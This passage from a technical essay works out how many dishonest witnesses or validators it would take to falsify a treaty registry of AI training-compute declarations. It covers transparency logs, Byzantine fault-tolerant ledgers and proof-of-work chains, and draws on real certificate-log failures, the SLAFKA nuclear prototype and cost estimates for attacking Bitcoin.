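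That many dishonest witnesses, 2k − n, are also enough. The other 2n − 2k witnesses are honest, and the operator divides them into two groups of n − k and shows each group a different tree. The dishonest witnesses sign both trees, so each tree gets k signatures.

With ten witnesses and a quorum of seven, the operator needs 14 signatures to complete the quorum for both tree A and tree B, so at least four witnesses must sign both. These four dishonest witnesses sign both trees, while three of the six honest witnesses sign only tree A and the other three sign only tree B. With a quorum of six, the operator needs only 12 signatures, and two dishonest witnesses are enough.

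In the original invented case, the developer files a true declaration and decides to alter it on the ninetieth day. By then, all the honest witnesses may have signed a head that covers the true declaration. If so, none of them will sign a head for the altered tree, and all k signatures on it must come from dishonest witnesses. A quorum of seven would therefore require seven dishonest witnesses, and a quorum of six would require six.

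This only holds if every honest witness has signed. A head becomes final with seven signatures, and if the operator stops there, three honest witnesses may have no record of the developer's declaration and could later sign the altered version in good faith. Four dishonest witnesses among the original seven would then complete the quorum, the same number needed to show two versions from the start. Operators should therefore keep collecting signatures after reaching the quorum.

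Witnesses can also stop the registry by refusing to sign. If n − k + 1 of them refuse, only k − 1 are left, one short of the quorum. With ten witnesses, that takes four refusals for a quorum of seven and five for a quorum of six. The registry would also stop if the same number of witnesses broke down at once.

For ten witnesses, the numbers at each quorum from five upwards are:

| Quorum | Dishonest witnesses needed to split the log from the start | Dishonest witnesses needed to replace a history that every honest witness has signed | Witnesses needed to block new heads |
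|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| 6 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 7 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 8 | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| 9 | 8 | 9 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 |

Raising the quorum by one means that two more witnesses must collude to split the log, but one fewer is needed to block filing. This is usually worthwhile, because everyone can see when a registry has stopped, while a split may go unnoticed for years. But at a quorum of nine, two uncooperative states could stop all filing, so a quorum of seven or eight looks more sensible than a higher or lower one.

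With a quorum of five, the operator can split the log without any dishonest witnesses by showing each tree to a different five. Valsorda discusses a quorum of three out of ten, which someone might choose to keep the service running when witnesses are offline. He warns that monitors, who read the whole log looking for false entries, would then need signatures from at least eight of the ten. Three and eight add up to 11, so at least one witness must have signed both the head the user accepted and the head the monitor read, but the protection fails if that one witness is dishonest.

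### Keeping the honest witnesses apart

The 2k − n figure assumes that the operator can keep the two groups of honest witnesses isolated from each other. If a witness in one group saw the head signed by a witness in the other, it would have two conflicting heads, both signed by the operator.

Isolation may be easy to arrange, because witnesses don't talk to one another under the *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*. The operator contacts each witness separately and collects the signatures. The specification says that monitors may need more signatures than ordinary users, or may need to contact witnesses directly, but it does not settle on a method.

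A registry could require its witnesses to exchange their latest heads every day. To avoid exposure, the operator would then have to show every honest witness the same tree and get a quorum of k dishonest witnesses to sign the other one. With ten witnesses, this raises the number of dishonest witnesses needed for a lasting split from four to seven at a quorum of seven, and from two to six at a quorum of six. The exchange can't be done retroactively, but it needs only a few hundred bytes a day from each witness.

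Even without an exchange, the attack gets riskier with time. Every dishonest witness has signed two conflicting heads, and if both surface, they are evidence against the witness as well as the operator. A split from the start also does not fully achieve the developer's aim in the invented case, because half the verifiers still hold a signed record of 3×10^26 FLOP.

### What has gone wrong with real logs

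The best evidence on how logs fail comes from website certificates, where public logs have operated for more than a decade. Andrew Ayer, who has monitored these logs for years through his service Cert Spotter, counted 23 failures since 2016 in his October 2025 talk, *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*. Sixteen were fatal, meaning the log could not continue.

| What went wrong | Fatal | Not fatal |
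|---|---|---|
| The log issued a receipt for an entry but never added the entry | 6 | 0 |
| The log added entries later than it had promised | 0 | 5 |
| The log was unavailable for days | 3 | 2 |
| The log signed inconsistent heads | 4 | 0 |
| The log lost data | 1 | 0 |
| The log contained an inconsistent entry | 1 | 0 |
| The log's private key was compromised | 1 | 0 |

Ayer attributes six failures to logs that accepted certificates before merging them into the tree, and six to an unsuitable way of storing data. He lists four more as having an unknown cause, probably also merging. Two came from fragile configuration and two from cosmic rays. The last three came from manual administration, too few resources and a security breach.

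None of the 23 is known to have been a deliberate fraud by an operator. Ayer says the checks were meant to catch malicious logs, but in practice they have caught innocent mistakes. The security breach was hostile, but an outsider was responsible. These cases show that the checks do find inconsistencies, but they are weaker evidence of how states would behave, because the operators of certificate logs have little to gain from a split view. The count also excludes any split view that went undetected.

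Some of the mistakes looked exactly like an attack. Sleevi (2016) reports in *Upcoming CT Log Removal* that a log run by Izenpe presented two conflicting trees because someone had used the same signing key for a test log. Chrome stopped accepting the Izenpe log as qualified. A log run by Venafi published inconsistent tree heads in February 2017, after an outage at Amazon's storage service. In *Venafi has produced inconsistent STHs*, Topletz (2017) traced the problem to the effort to restore the log quickly and said that no certificates had been lost.

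A log called Yeti 2022 failed because of one wrong bit. *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (Ayer, 2021) recounts how Ayer's monitor downloaded the first 65,569,149 entries and computed a root that didn't match the signed one. He found the faulty entry and flipped each bit of its hash in turn until he got the hash in the tree. A hardware fault or a cosmic ray had probably flipped that bit. The operator had already signed a head for that number of entries, so it could not repair the log without finding an entry that fit the wrong hash, which it could not do.

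The key compromise was probably the one at DigiCert's Log Server 2, which an attacker broke into in May 2020 through a flaw in its management software. Ayer points out that someone with a stolen key could have signed false receipts for certificates that were never in the log. If verifiers also require signatures from a quorum of witnesses, a thief needs those as well as the key. O'Brien (2020) wrote in *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2* that Chrome can't tell accidental from intentional misbehaviour and treats them alike.

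Losing a log did little harm to website owners, since browsers require receipts from several logs for each certificate. A registry could similarly have every declaration filed in two or three logs run by different operators. It could also avoid many of the failures by following Ayer's main recommendation to issue a receipt only after the entry is under a signed and stored head. Let's Encrypt (2025), which issues free website certificates, has adopted a log design that works this way and removes the merge delay. Ayer estimates that his recommendations together would have prevented 12 to 18 of the 23 failures.

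A registry of training runs would also be much smaller than a certificate log, which should make it easier to run. In *DigiCert working to address log issues* (2025), the company worried about a log that had reached 1.25 billion entries, when it had tested its software only up to a billion. But the operator of a small registry could still reuse a key or botch a recovery.

Witnesses can't detect when a log serves the wrong data for old entries if its tree and heads are still correct. Let's Encrypt's Oak 2022 log did this for 370 entries for more than three months after a database migration, and consistency proofs kept working. According to *Oak 2022* (Gable, 2022), most monitors missed the problem because they download new entries and don't go back to old ones. The engineers recovered the right data from a copy that Google had kept.

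Gable notes that a log's operator could do the same thing on purpose, by waiting until the monitors had checked an entry and then serving something else. In the invented case, the operator could leave the tree unchanged and hand out a text with the figure 9×10^25. This needs no dishonest witnesses, but it fails as soon as a reader hashes the text and compares it with the tree. The remedy is to download the whole log again at intervals and recompute the root, which takes less than a second of computing for a few hundred declarations.

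### Who runs witnesses in 2026

Most public witnesses are still in testing. The Witness Network, which Valsorda used for his key server, lists witnesses and the logs they have agreed to check. Google's TrustFabric team runs development and staging witnesses and is preparing one for production. Google warns that it may reset the development witness without notice, which would erase the record of earlier log states that the witness needs to detect conflicting versions.

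IPng Networks, which also operates certificate logs, similarly offers testing and staging witnesses but has no launch date for a production witness. It has tested the staging witness with 50,000 logs, so capacity is unlikely to be a problem for a registry. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* describes a staging witness that runs in the same process as the company's staging certificate logs, holds its keys in ordinary software, and has "decent odds of encountering bugs".

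Sigsum is further along and has a policy for production use that names two logs and three witnesses. Rudberg (2026), in *Named policies for Sigsum*, says that Glasklar Teknik, Mullvad VPN and Tillitis each run a witness, and acknowledges that all three companies have the same parent. Glasklar and Mullvad also run the two logs. One parent therefore owns all the companies whose keys would be needed to show a split view, although Rudberg expects later policies to add more independent witnesses.

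Transparency.dev describes ArmoredWitness, a network of 15 small devices held by trusted custodians. The hardware and software are open to inspection, and a public log records each firmware release, which makes secret changes harder. But TrustFabric operates the network, and Transparency.dev counts the network as one "reputational unit", so for the threshold it is closer to one witness than to 15.

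Valsorda's key server accepts a head signed by two of three witnesses, which are run by TrustFabric, Mullvad and Geomys. The formula gives 2 × 2 − 3 = 1, so one dishonest witness is enough for a split. Geomys, Valsorda's own organisation, also runs the key server, so the operator already controls the one witness it would need. That may be acceptable in a demonstration, but a treaty registry should not count its operator's own witness towards the quorum.

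A registry's member states could each run a witness cheaply, and rival states have better reasons to distrust one another than most companies do. They would still have to consider alliances when choosing a quorum. If ten states each ran one witness and the quorum were six, the developer's own government and one ally could show two versions of the log with the operator's help. With a quorum of seven, they would need two more states to collude with them.

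## What does a jointly run ledger add, and what majority must stay honest?

Witnesses limit what a log's operator can do with existing entries, but the operator still decides which entries to add. It can delay or refuse a declaration without the witnesses knowing, because they see only log heads. In a distributed ledger, several parties called validators replace the operator. Each keeps the whole record, and an entry becomes final once enough of them have voted for it.

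Some validators may lie, and they may tell different lies to different people. Computer scientists call this a Byzantine fault, after *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), a paper on keeping computers reliable when a component sends out conflicting information.

### Three parties and one liar

In the paper's story, a general sends an order to his lieutenants, and any of them, including the general, may be a traitor. The loyal lieutenants must all follow the same order, and if the general is loyal, they must follow his. With three people, one of them a traitor, no method guarantees both conditions.

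The same argument applies to a registry. Suppose a developer telephones two states with its compute figure, and each state then tells the other what it heard. Compare two cases:

- The developer honestly tells both states 3×10^26 FLOP, but state B lies and tells state A that it heard 9×10^25.
- The developer lies, telling state A 3×10^26 and state B 9×10^25. State B honestly passes on what it heard.

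State A hears the same two figures in both cases. It must record the developer's figure when the developer is honest, and since it can't tell the cases apart, it must also do so when the developer lies. By the same reasoning, B must record what the developer told it. The two honest states therefore end up with different records when the developer lies.

Lamport and colleagues extend this to larger groups by letting each of the three parties act for a third of the members. If a group of 3m members could cope with m traitors, three parties could cope with one, which is impossible. A group therefore needs at least 3m + 1 members to cope with m traitors, so more than two thirds must be honest.

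If the developer signs its figures, state B can't misreport what it received. If the developer sends A and B different figures, they can compare the signed copies and see that the developer lied. Lamport and colleagues show that with unforgeable signatures, the honest parties can agree however many of the others are dishonest.

Most ledgers would still require two thirds of their members to be honest even though a registry's declarations would be signed, because the result for signed messages assumes that a party can tell when a message isn't coming. Between rival states, silence could mean a refusal, a broken cable or an attack on the network.

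### Why the limit is still one third

Castro and Liskov (2002), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery*, describe a ledger that stays consistent however long messages take to arrive. They point out that delaying an honest machine's messages is usually easier than taking over the machine, so a design that relies on prompt delivery is easier to attack.

Suppose up to f of the n validators are dishonest. The ledger can't require more than n − f votes, because the other f validators may never answer. But the validators that haven't voted may be honest and merely slow, in which case all f dishonest validators may be among those that voted.

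If two different declarations each collect n − f votes for the same place in the record, at least n − 2f validators must have voted for both, by the same counting as for witnesses. Up to f of these may be dishonest, and at least one must be honest to prevent the conflict, so n − 2f must be greater than f, which means n > 3f.

The smallest ledger that tolerates f dishonest validators therefore has n = 3f + 1 validators and a quorum of 2f + 1. Four validators with a quorum of three tolerate one dishonest validator, and ten with a quorum of seven tolerate three.

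### One declaration, ten validators

In Castro and Liskov's procedure, one validator acts as leader and proposes the order of entries. Applied to the developer's declaration of 3×10^26 FLOP, a vote among ten validators goes like this:

1. The developer signs the declaration and sends it to all ten.
2. The leader gives it the next free number, 2, and sends that number and the declaration's hash to the other nine.
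3. Each of the nine checks that the declaration is genuine and that it has not already accepted a different one for number 2 from this leader. If so, it tells everyone that it agrees.
4. A validator that holds the leader's proposal and six matching agreements knows that seven validators accept the number. It sends everyone a commit message.
5. A validator that has seven matching commit messages, including its own, treats the declaration as final and records it after entry 1.
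6. Each validator sends the developer a confirmation. The developer accepts the result when four confirmations match, since at most three validators are supposed to be dishonest.

The agreements in step 3 prevent one leader from getting two declarations accepted under the same number. The commit messages protect the declaration if the leader fails. A new leader must ask a quorum what it has already accepted, and by then enough validators have the declaration that the new leader is sure to find it.

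If the leader ignores a declaration or stops proposing entries, the other validators notice the delay and the next validator in a fixed rotation takes over.

Castro and Liskov built a file system on their procedure. Running on four and on seven machines, it was between 2 per cent faster and 24 per cent slower than ordinary file systems on one machine. That difference would not matter for a registry that receives a few declarations a month.

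A registry would need to change two details of Castro and Liskov's design, however. Their validators authenticate messages with secret keys shared by each pair of machines, which is fast but convinces only the recipient, because the recipient could have produced the same authentication code itself. The validators also periodically discard old votes to save space. A registry should use signatures and keep every vote, because the votes are its evidence if the record is disputed.

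### What four or seven dishonest validators can do

With ten validators and a quorum of seven, four dishonest members can halt the ledger by not voting, because only six are left.

If three of the honest validators can't reach the other three, the four dishonest validators can also split the record by voting for a different version with each group, as dishonest witnesses would. One of the four must be leader to propose both versions, but they can stall the voting until the rotation reaches one of them.

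Seven dishonest validators can finalise a second entry at any time without any honest votes, but the three honest validators will still have the original entry and the votes for it.

These numbers are lower when readers are careless. Someone who accepts four matching answers, as the developer does in step 6, can be fooled by four dishonest validators, so anyone who consults the registry later should ask for seven signed commit messages.

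These are the same thresholds as for a log with seven of ten witnesses. The log is slightly harder to attack in one respect, because the dishonest witnesses also need the operator's signing key. So protection against rewriting isn't a good reason to choose a ledger over a well-witnessed log.

A better reason to run the ledger jointly is that no single party can refuse an entry. A state sends its declaration to all ten validators. Four dishonest validators can still keep the declaration from becoming final, but the other six hold signed copies and can confirm that the state filed. In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) consider this resistance to censorship the most distinctive security property of blockchains (ledgers that store entries in linked blocks), at least in principle.

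The validators also agree on the order of entries before accepting them, so they can enforce rules that depend on that order. Suppose a company declares that it has sold the same 10,000 chips to two different buyers. A log would record both sales and leave readers to notice the conflict, whereas validators can reject the second entry. This matters more for a registry of chips than for one of training runs, where declarations rarely conflict.

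The drawback is that validators have to do more than witnesses, since they must store the whole record, not just a log head, and stay online to vote. Castro and Liskov also note that their procedure does not stop a dishonest validator from leaking what it stores.

### Ledgers with two, three or four parties

An agreement on AI training might begin with only two states, which is too few for the usual formula to tolerate even one dishonest member. The options for small groups are:

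| Parties | Quorum | Dishonest parties needed to split the record | Dishonest parties needed to finalise entries alone | Parties needed to halt it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 7 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 10 | 7 | 4 | 7 | 4 |

If two states run the ledger and every entry needs both signatures, the ledger is two copies of a file in which both sides have signed every entry. Neither state can change anything alone, because it can't produce the other's signature on the new version. This gives strong protection against rewriting without a third party.

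Either state can block new entries by refusing to sign. It could refuse to sign its rival's declaration and then accuse the rival of not filing. The rival can show its own signature on the declaration, but that doesn't prove when it sent the declaration. Whoever signs an entry second also briefly holds both signatures while the other state holds only its own. A state can limit this imbalance by refusing to sign the next entry until it has a complete copy of the last.

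Adding a neutral third party and accepting any two signatures prevents one party from blocking an entry by refusing to sign, but it lets one dishonest party create two conflicting versions of the record. The developer's government could sign the true declaration with the neutral party and a false one with the rival state. Each version would have two signatures, and each honest party would think its version was final.

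The honest parties could prevent this by exchanging everything they have signed and waiting before they treat an entry as final. Lamport and colleagues showed that three parties using signed messages can cope with one liar if their messages reliably arrive in time. A registry could easily wait a week, but the protection would depend on nobody being able to cut off communication between the two honest parties for that long.

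The neutral party would also have a lot of power, because the two states will often disagree and its signature will then decide what goes into the record. A state that could bribe or threaten the neutral party could finalise entries without the other state's agreement.

Requiring all three signatures would bring back the problem of the two-state ledger, with three parties able to halt the record instead of two.

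Four parties with a quorum of three are the smallest group that can tolerate one dishonest member without relying on messages arriving on time. No single party can split the record or halt it. That protection fails if each rival brings an ally, because two allies acting together can do both, so the other two parties have to be independent of the rivals and of each other. The ledger needs seven members to tolerate a pair of allies and ten to tolerate a group of three.

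### When validators fail together

These numbers are limits on how many dishonest validators a ledger can tolerate. They don't measure how likely it is to have that many. Castro and Liskov say that having several validators brings little benefit if whatever makes one fail is likely to make the others fail too.

Suppose each of ten validators has a 5 per cent chance of being compromised in a given year. If these risks are independent, the chance that four or more are compromised in the same year is about 0.1 per cent. But if all ten run the same program, an attacker who finds a serious flaw in it can compromise them all at once. If there is a 5 per cent chance of that happening in a given year, the chance that four or more are compromised is at least 5 per cent, about fifty times as high.

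Castro and Liskov recommend having different people run the validators, in different places and with different configurations. Validators can also run different software, written by separate teams. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2020), a commentary on an earlier version of their work, warns that this is difficult and doesn't always help, because programmers tend to make similar mistakes in the same tricky places. Rival states would probably want to write their own software anyway because they distrust each other, which reduces the problem.

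Distrust between rivals does not stop allies from colluding, so alliances matter here as much as they do for witnesses. In a registry for two rival blocs, each bloc should have at most three of the ten votes, and states outside both should have at least four. Those four states would also need to be independent of one another, and four such states with an interest in frontier AI may be hard to find.

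An attacker can also steal validators' keys without the owners knowing. The thresholds are numbers of keys, so a thief with seven could finalise entries even if all ten states were honest. Castro and Liskov propose restoring every validator to a clean state at regular intervals, even if nothing seems wrong. The attacker then has to compromise more than a third of them within a short period, possibly a few minutes, instead of one at a time over years. Validators should also destroy signing keys they no longer use, because somebody who collected seven old ones could sign a false version of an old entry.

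The country where a validator's computers are located could also force the validator to cooperate. If several states rented space in one country's data centres, that country's government might gain control of those states' votes.

*The Birthmark Standard* (Ryan, 2026) proposes a ledger run by journalism organisations for authenticating photographs, and considers this kind of coercion. The design assumes that attackers control at most 33 per cent of the validators, and that the others would remove any validator under legal compulsion. Nobody has tested this in practice. The others would also have to find out about the compulsion, which a secret court order could prevent. If major decisions need a 67 per cent majority, as Ryan proposes, four coerced validators out of ten could block their own removal.

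### How conflicting votes identify the culprits

When a ledger splits, anyone who has both sets of signatures can identify the validators responsible, just as they could identify dishonest witnesses from conflicting log heads. They don't need to trust either side, because an honest validator would never sign two entries for the same number in the same round. Researchers call this property accountable safety, and they call the study of how to find the culprits from such records protocol forensics.

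Guilt is harder to prove if the conflicting votes come from different rounds. An honest validator may vote for one declaration, see the leader fail before that declaration becomes final, and properly vote for another under the next leader. Whether the votes prove guilt depends on the ledger's rules. Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2024), in *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus*, note that some designs related to Castro and Liskov's provide a "certificate of guilt" based on conflicting votes, and build their own ledger on one of these designs.

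Accountability works less well against validators that halt a ledger. A missing vote leaves no signature, and the validator can blame its connection. Signatures also don't show who used a key, so a state whose key had been stolen would look guilty. No one can use the evidence until someone compares the two versions of the ledger, which the attackers will try to prevent.

Even so, the prospect of exposure may matter more to states than to anonymous computer operators. If four governments signed two versions of a treaty record, their rivals would have the signatures as proof.

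### When a forfeited deposit would deter an attack

Some ledgers also punish culprits automatically. In a proof-of-stake ledger, each validator locks up a deposit. Its votes count in proportion to that deposit, and it can lose it by signing conflicting entries. Ethereum, a large public blockchain, has worked this way since September 2022.

Budish and colleagues examine when such a penalty can make every successful attack cost the attackers money without harming honest validators. For this, the conflicting votes have to identify some culprits, the honest validators have to learn of them before the culprits withdraw their deposits, and validators have to agree on the penalty while the attackers are still trying to disrupt the ledger.

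Whether this is possible depends on how long messages can take and how much of the total deposit the attackers control. If ten validators have equal deposits, the results are:

| Dishonest validators | If there is no limit on message delays | If there is a known limit on message delays |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | They can't split the ledger. | They can't split the ledger. |
| 4 to 6 | They can split it, and no design can ensure that they lose their deposits. | They can split it, but a suitable design makes them pay. |
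| 7 or more | No design can ensure that they lose their deposits. | No design can ensure that they alone pay. |

The middle row is the most useful for a registry. Suppose four dishonest validators show one record to three honest validators and a different record to another three. If the two groups can't compare records for a year, the four have a year to withdraw their deposits. If the groups are sure to make contact within two weeks and deposits stay locked for a month, the four will still have deposits to lose.

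The limit on delays can be days or weeks long. Budish and colleagues' design allows that much time for communication during an attack, including outside the network, and runs at normal network speed when there is no attack. States could meet such a limit by having their embassies compare records every week.

The protection fails once attackers hold two thirds of the deposits. Seven attackers among the ten validators would form a quorum by themselves, so they could refuse to finalise the penalty. The results also hold only if validators stay online. If honest validators can come and go, no design can guarantee a targeted penalty for attackers with half or more of the resources, because a newcomer can't tell which group was absent and which only pretended to be.

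A registry run by states probably shouldn't use deposits at all. Public blockchains need them partly because anyone can join under any number of names, whereas a treaty would list its validators. Budish thinks a fixed limit on dishonest members is a reasonable basis for security when the participants are known, such as the servers of one company. In an open network, he argues, one must also consider how much it would cost someone to acquire enough of the votes.

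Rival states fall in between, since they are known to one another but may have strong reasons to cheat. If each deposited $100 million, the four that split the ledger would lose $400 million, which a government might consider a reasonable price for hiding a large training run. States depositing dollars would also need a bank they all trusted to hold the money, whereas Ethereum's deposits are in a currency that the ledger itself controls.

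### The nuclear-safeguards prototype SLAFKA

States already file declarations about nuclear material under international agreements, and one project has tried putting them on a shared ledger. Finland's nuclear regulator (STUK), the University of New South Wales and the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, began work in 2019 on a prototype called SLAFKA and launched it in Helsinki on 10 March 2020.

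Under the existing arrangements, Finnish operators reported to the European Commission by unencrypted e-mail. STUK, the Commission and the International Atomic Energy Agency kept separate databases and didn't compare their totals, so an error could go unnoticed for a long time.

Finland was also building a repository for spent nuclear fuel more than 400 metres underground. It would take in fuel for about a century, and inspectors would be unable to examine the fuel once it was in place, so the records would have to remain convincing on their own. Inspectors of AI training would face a similar problem, since they can't observe a run after it has ended.

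SLAFKA has six fictional participants: two nuclear power companies, the operator of the repository, and a national, a regional and an international regulator. The operators enter each batch of material they produce, receive, ship or lose, and can see only their own stock and incoming shipments. Regulators can see every batch and mark it as verified after an inspection. Any later change to the batch removes the mark. The international regulator sees less about the exact location of material than the other two regulators.

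The prototype in the Stimson Center's *DLT Prototype for Nuclear Materials Control* handled shipments well. The recipient has to accept a batch as the sender described it, then enter its own measurement separately if it differs. This addresses what the paper calls "transit matching", linking one facility's report of a shipment to another's report of its arrival. A registry of chips could use the same rule for sales.

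Regulators could also see changes as operators entered them, instead of waiting 30 to 60 days for a report. But this made it unclear which entries counted as official, because operators normally check their figures before filing them each month. A developer that updated its compute total during training would face the same uncertainty.

SLAFKA did not test how many participants have to be honest. It had no voting rule, and each transaction needed approval only from the participant that proposed it. The user interface blocked entries that broke the rules, but the Stimson Center acknowledges that a participant could in theory propose and approve an invalid one. The team left voting out partly because nobody had worked out whose approval a transaction should require in nuclear accounting. The team also did not design the prototype to be secure.

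SLAFKA is reasonable evidence that a ledger can follow a treaty's reporting and confidentiality rules, but not that it can withstand dishonest members. Stimson's report says that putting incorrect data on a blockchain does not correct them, and that inspectors still have to visit facilities and check the records against the material.

Finland could not adopt SLAFKA alone, because its operators report through Euratom, the European nuclear body. The team planned to demonstrate the prototype to Euratom officials, but the COVID-19 pandemic prevented an in-person presentation, and the team's 2020 report listed the demonstration as a next step. The project's page, Stimson Center's *SLAFKA Prototype*, still describes it as a prototype.

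## What does it cost to rewrite a record protected by proof of work?

Witnesses and validators protect a record only if somebody has first decided who they are. Bitcoin has no list of approved participants. Anyone can join under any number of names, so whoever invented the most names would win a vote by name. Nakamoto (2008), in *Bitcoin*, proposed counting computation instead. Every addition to the record must carry evidence of costly computation, called proof of work. If two versions of the record exist, the one with more work behind it is the official one.

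### The puzzle behind each block

Bitcoin's record is a chain of blocks, each holding a batch of payments. In a registry, the blocks would hold declarations. Miners compete to add each block as follows:

1. A miner collects new entries, checks their signatures, and puts them in a draft block together with the hash of the previous block.
2. It adds an arbitrary string, called a nonce, and hashes the whole draft.
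3. If the hash begins with enough zeros, the block is valid. If not, the miner changes the nonce and tries again.
4. The successful miner sends the block to everyone else. They can check it almost instantly, and then start on the next one.
5. The miner collects a reward of new bitcoins, plus fees from the people whose payments are in the block.

Nobody knows a better way to find a valid hash than trial and error. Budish gives the example of a block from January 2024 whose hash starts with 19 zeros. Each character of a hash has 16 possible values, so a single attempt had about a one in 75 billion trillion (16^19) chance of producing those zeros. Bitcoin resets the difficulty roughly every two weeks to keep the average at one block every ten minutes, however many miners there are.

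If a forger changes an old entry, the hash of its block changes too and almost certainly no longer starts with the required zeros. The forger then has to solve that block's puzzle again, along with the puzzle for every later block, because each block contains the hash of the one before it. This means repeating all the work that miners have done since the entry, whereas the operator of an ordinary log could rebuild a million-entry tree in seconds.

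The forger also has to overtake the honest miners, who keep adding blocks in the meantime. Nodes compare chains by total work rather than number of blocks, so a long run of easy blocks doesn't help.

Proof of work gives newcomers some protection that a log doesn't. A verifier with no old log heads can't tell an altered log from the original, but it can tell which of two chains took more work. Nakamoto intended machines to leave the network and return at will, accepting the chain as proof of what had happened while they were away.

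### Attackers with less than half the power

Suppose the next block comes from an honest miner with probability p and from the attacker with probability q, with q smaller than p. Let r be the attacker's chance of ever gaining one block on the honest chain. Either the attacker finds the next block, or it falls one further behind and has to gain two. That gives r = q + p × r², and the solution that applies here is r = q/p. An attacker who is z blocks behind has to gain a block z times, so its chance of ever catching up is (q/p)^z. BSV Blockchain's *Probability Analysis* quotes Nakamoto's comparison of the attacker to a gambler with unlimited credit trying to break even.

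| Blocks behind | Attacker with 10% of the power | Attacker with 30% of the power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 43% |
| 6 (one hour) | 1 in 531,000 | 1 in 161 |
| 144 (one day) | about 10^-137 | about 10^-53 |
| 12,960 (90 days) | about 10^-12,367 | about 10^-4,769 |

The table in Nakamoto's paper covers an attacker who starts work in secret as soon as the entry goes in, and who may have found a few blocks before anyone relies on the entry. With 10 per cent of the computing power, the attacker has a 0.09 per cent chance of success against someone who waits for five blocks. With 30 per cent, the chance is almost 18 per cent after five blocks and 4 per cent after ten, and it falls below 0.1 per cent only after 24 blocks, or four hours. A registry should therefore treat a declaration as provisional for at least its first day.

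Soroush Farokhnia and Amir Kafshdar Goharshady argued in 2024 that reversing recent Bitcoin blocks doesn't necessarily take a majority of the mining power. But an attacker without a majority relies on a lucky streak over a few blocks. Waiting for such a streak wouldn't help the developer in the invented case, because its declaration is 90 days old.

### Rewriting a declaration after 90 days

The developer needs more computing power than all the honest miners combined. If it has *a* times as much and starts from a point *D* days back, each day it does as much work as the honest miners do in *a* days. The gap therefore shrinks by *a* − 1 days' worth of honest work per day, and the developer catches up after *D*/(*a* − 1) days.

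An attacker would need 900 days to rewrite the 90-day-old declaration with 1.1 times the honest power, 180 days with 1.5 times, and 90 days with twice as much. The term "51% attack" is misleading here, because an attacker with 51 per cent of the total power has only 1.04 times the honest power and would need about six years.

The developer could instead take over existing miners. This removes them from the honest side, but the old blocks still contain the work of the whole network. With a share s of all miners, redoing D days of work takes D/(2s − 1) days. For 90 days of work, that is 450 days with 60 per cent of miners, and it would still be 90 days with all of them.

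If the developer expects when it files that it may want to change the figure, it can start mining a secret chain that day. It then needs only slightly more power than the honest miners to be ready on the ninetieth day. Budish calculates that for an attack prepared over one week, the cheapest choice is to use 1.07 times the honest miners' power. But the developer has to pay for three months of mining before it knows whether it will want to change the figure.

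### Estimates for Bitcoin

Published estimates of what it costs to control Bitcoin differ widely. *Sabotaging Bitcoin* (Farokhnia and Goharshady, 2025) puts the cost of a majority of the mining power at roughly $6.77 billion. Budish calculated in August 2023 that matching the whole network would take about 2.3 million machines, costing $11.5 billion at a retail price of $4,983 each. *LASB* (Wang, Wu and Neumueller, 2026) estimates $24.1 billion for hardware and energy under the conditions of 8 January 2026.

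The highest of these may still be too low for an attacker who buys new machines. Wang and colleagues set the target at 382 exahashes per second, which is 51 per cent of the network's 750. They seem to assume that the attacker buys new machines, because they price about 1.4 million current machines and compare that number with a year's factory output. But an attacker who added 382 exahashes per second to the honest miners' 750 would have only 34 per cent of the total. The target would be enough only if the attacker took over machines that were already mining.

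The network has also grown. By late November 2026 it was running at about 1,040 exahashes per second. The table scales up the hardware, power and cost figures of Wang and colleagues to an outsider facing that network:

| Power relative to honest miners | Days to rewrite the declaration | Machines | Electrical load | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 900 | 4.2 million | 15 GW | $72 billion |
| 1.5 | 180 | 5.7 million | 21 GW | $98 billion |
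| 2 | 90 | 7.6 million | 28 GW | $131 billion |

These costs are rough and come to about $17,000 per machine, including some electricity. At $5,000 per machine, close to the retail price Budish found for an older model, the hardware in the last row would cost $38 billion. Electricity at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour would add $3 billion for the 90-day attack and $17 billion for the 900-day attack.

The first row is also unrealistic because it assumes the honest miners buy nothing for two and a half years. An attacker with 1.1 times their power in January 2026 would have had 825 exahashes, and the honest miners would have overtaken it by November.

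If the developer paid $30,000 for each of the 100,000 AI chips it used for training, the chips cost $3 billion. Rewriting the declaration in 90 days would cost 13 to 44 times as much.

### Obstacles that money doesn't remove

Factories make about 3 million mining machines a year, according to Wang and colleagues, so the 90-day attack would need two and a half years of world production. Machine prices would also rise. They rose three- to fivefold in the boom of 2017 and 2018.

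The developer's AI chips would be no substitute for mining chips. Bitcoin miners use chips that can do almost nothing except compute SHA-256, and Budish estimates that these are at least 10,000 times more cost-efficient at it than general-purpose computers. He also estimates that all of Amazon's cloud computers together would amount to about 0.05 per cent of Bitcoin's computing power.

Renting mining machines wouldn't work either, since the rental market that Wang and colleagues examined offers less than a hundred-thousandth of the computing power the network uses. The ten largest listed mining companies together have about 370 exahashes per second, but an attacker could hardly buy them without shareholders and regulators noticing. An electrical load of 28 gigawatts would also be hard to hide, since it is 350 times the 80-megawatt level at which, according to Wang and colleagues, American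 reporting rules apply. Their economic argument concerns attackers who want a profit, but they think even a state willing to lose money would struggle to conceal the machines and the power supply.

An attacker who bribes existing miners doesn't have to build anything. *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* (2023) argues that bribery can be cheap when miners are small, because each one bears little of the damage it causes by taking part. Cheap bribery seems more plausible for an attack lasting hours than for one lasting 450 days. If 60 per cent of miners left to work on a secret chain, blocks on the public chain would at first take 25 minutes instead of ten. *Bitcoin Security* predicts that even a 30 per cent drop in mining power would trigger an immediate investigation.

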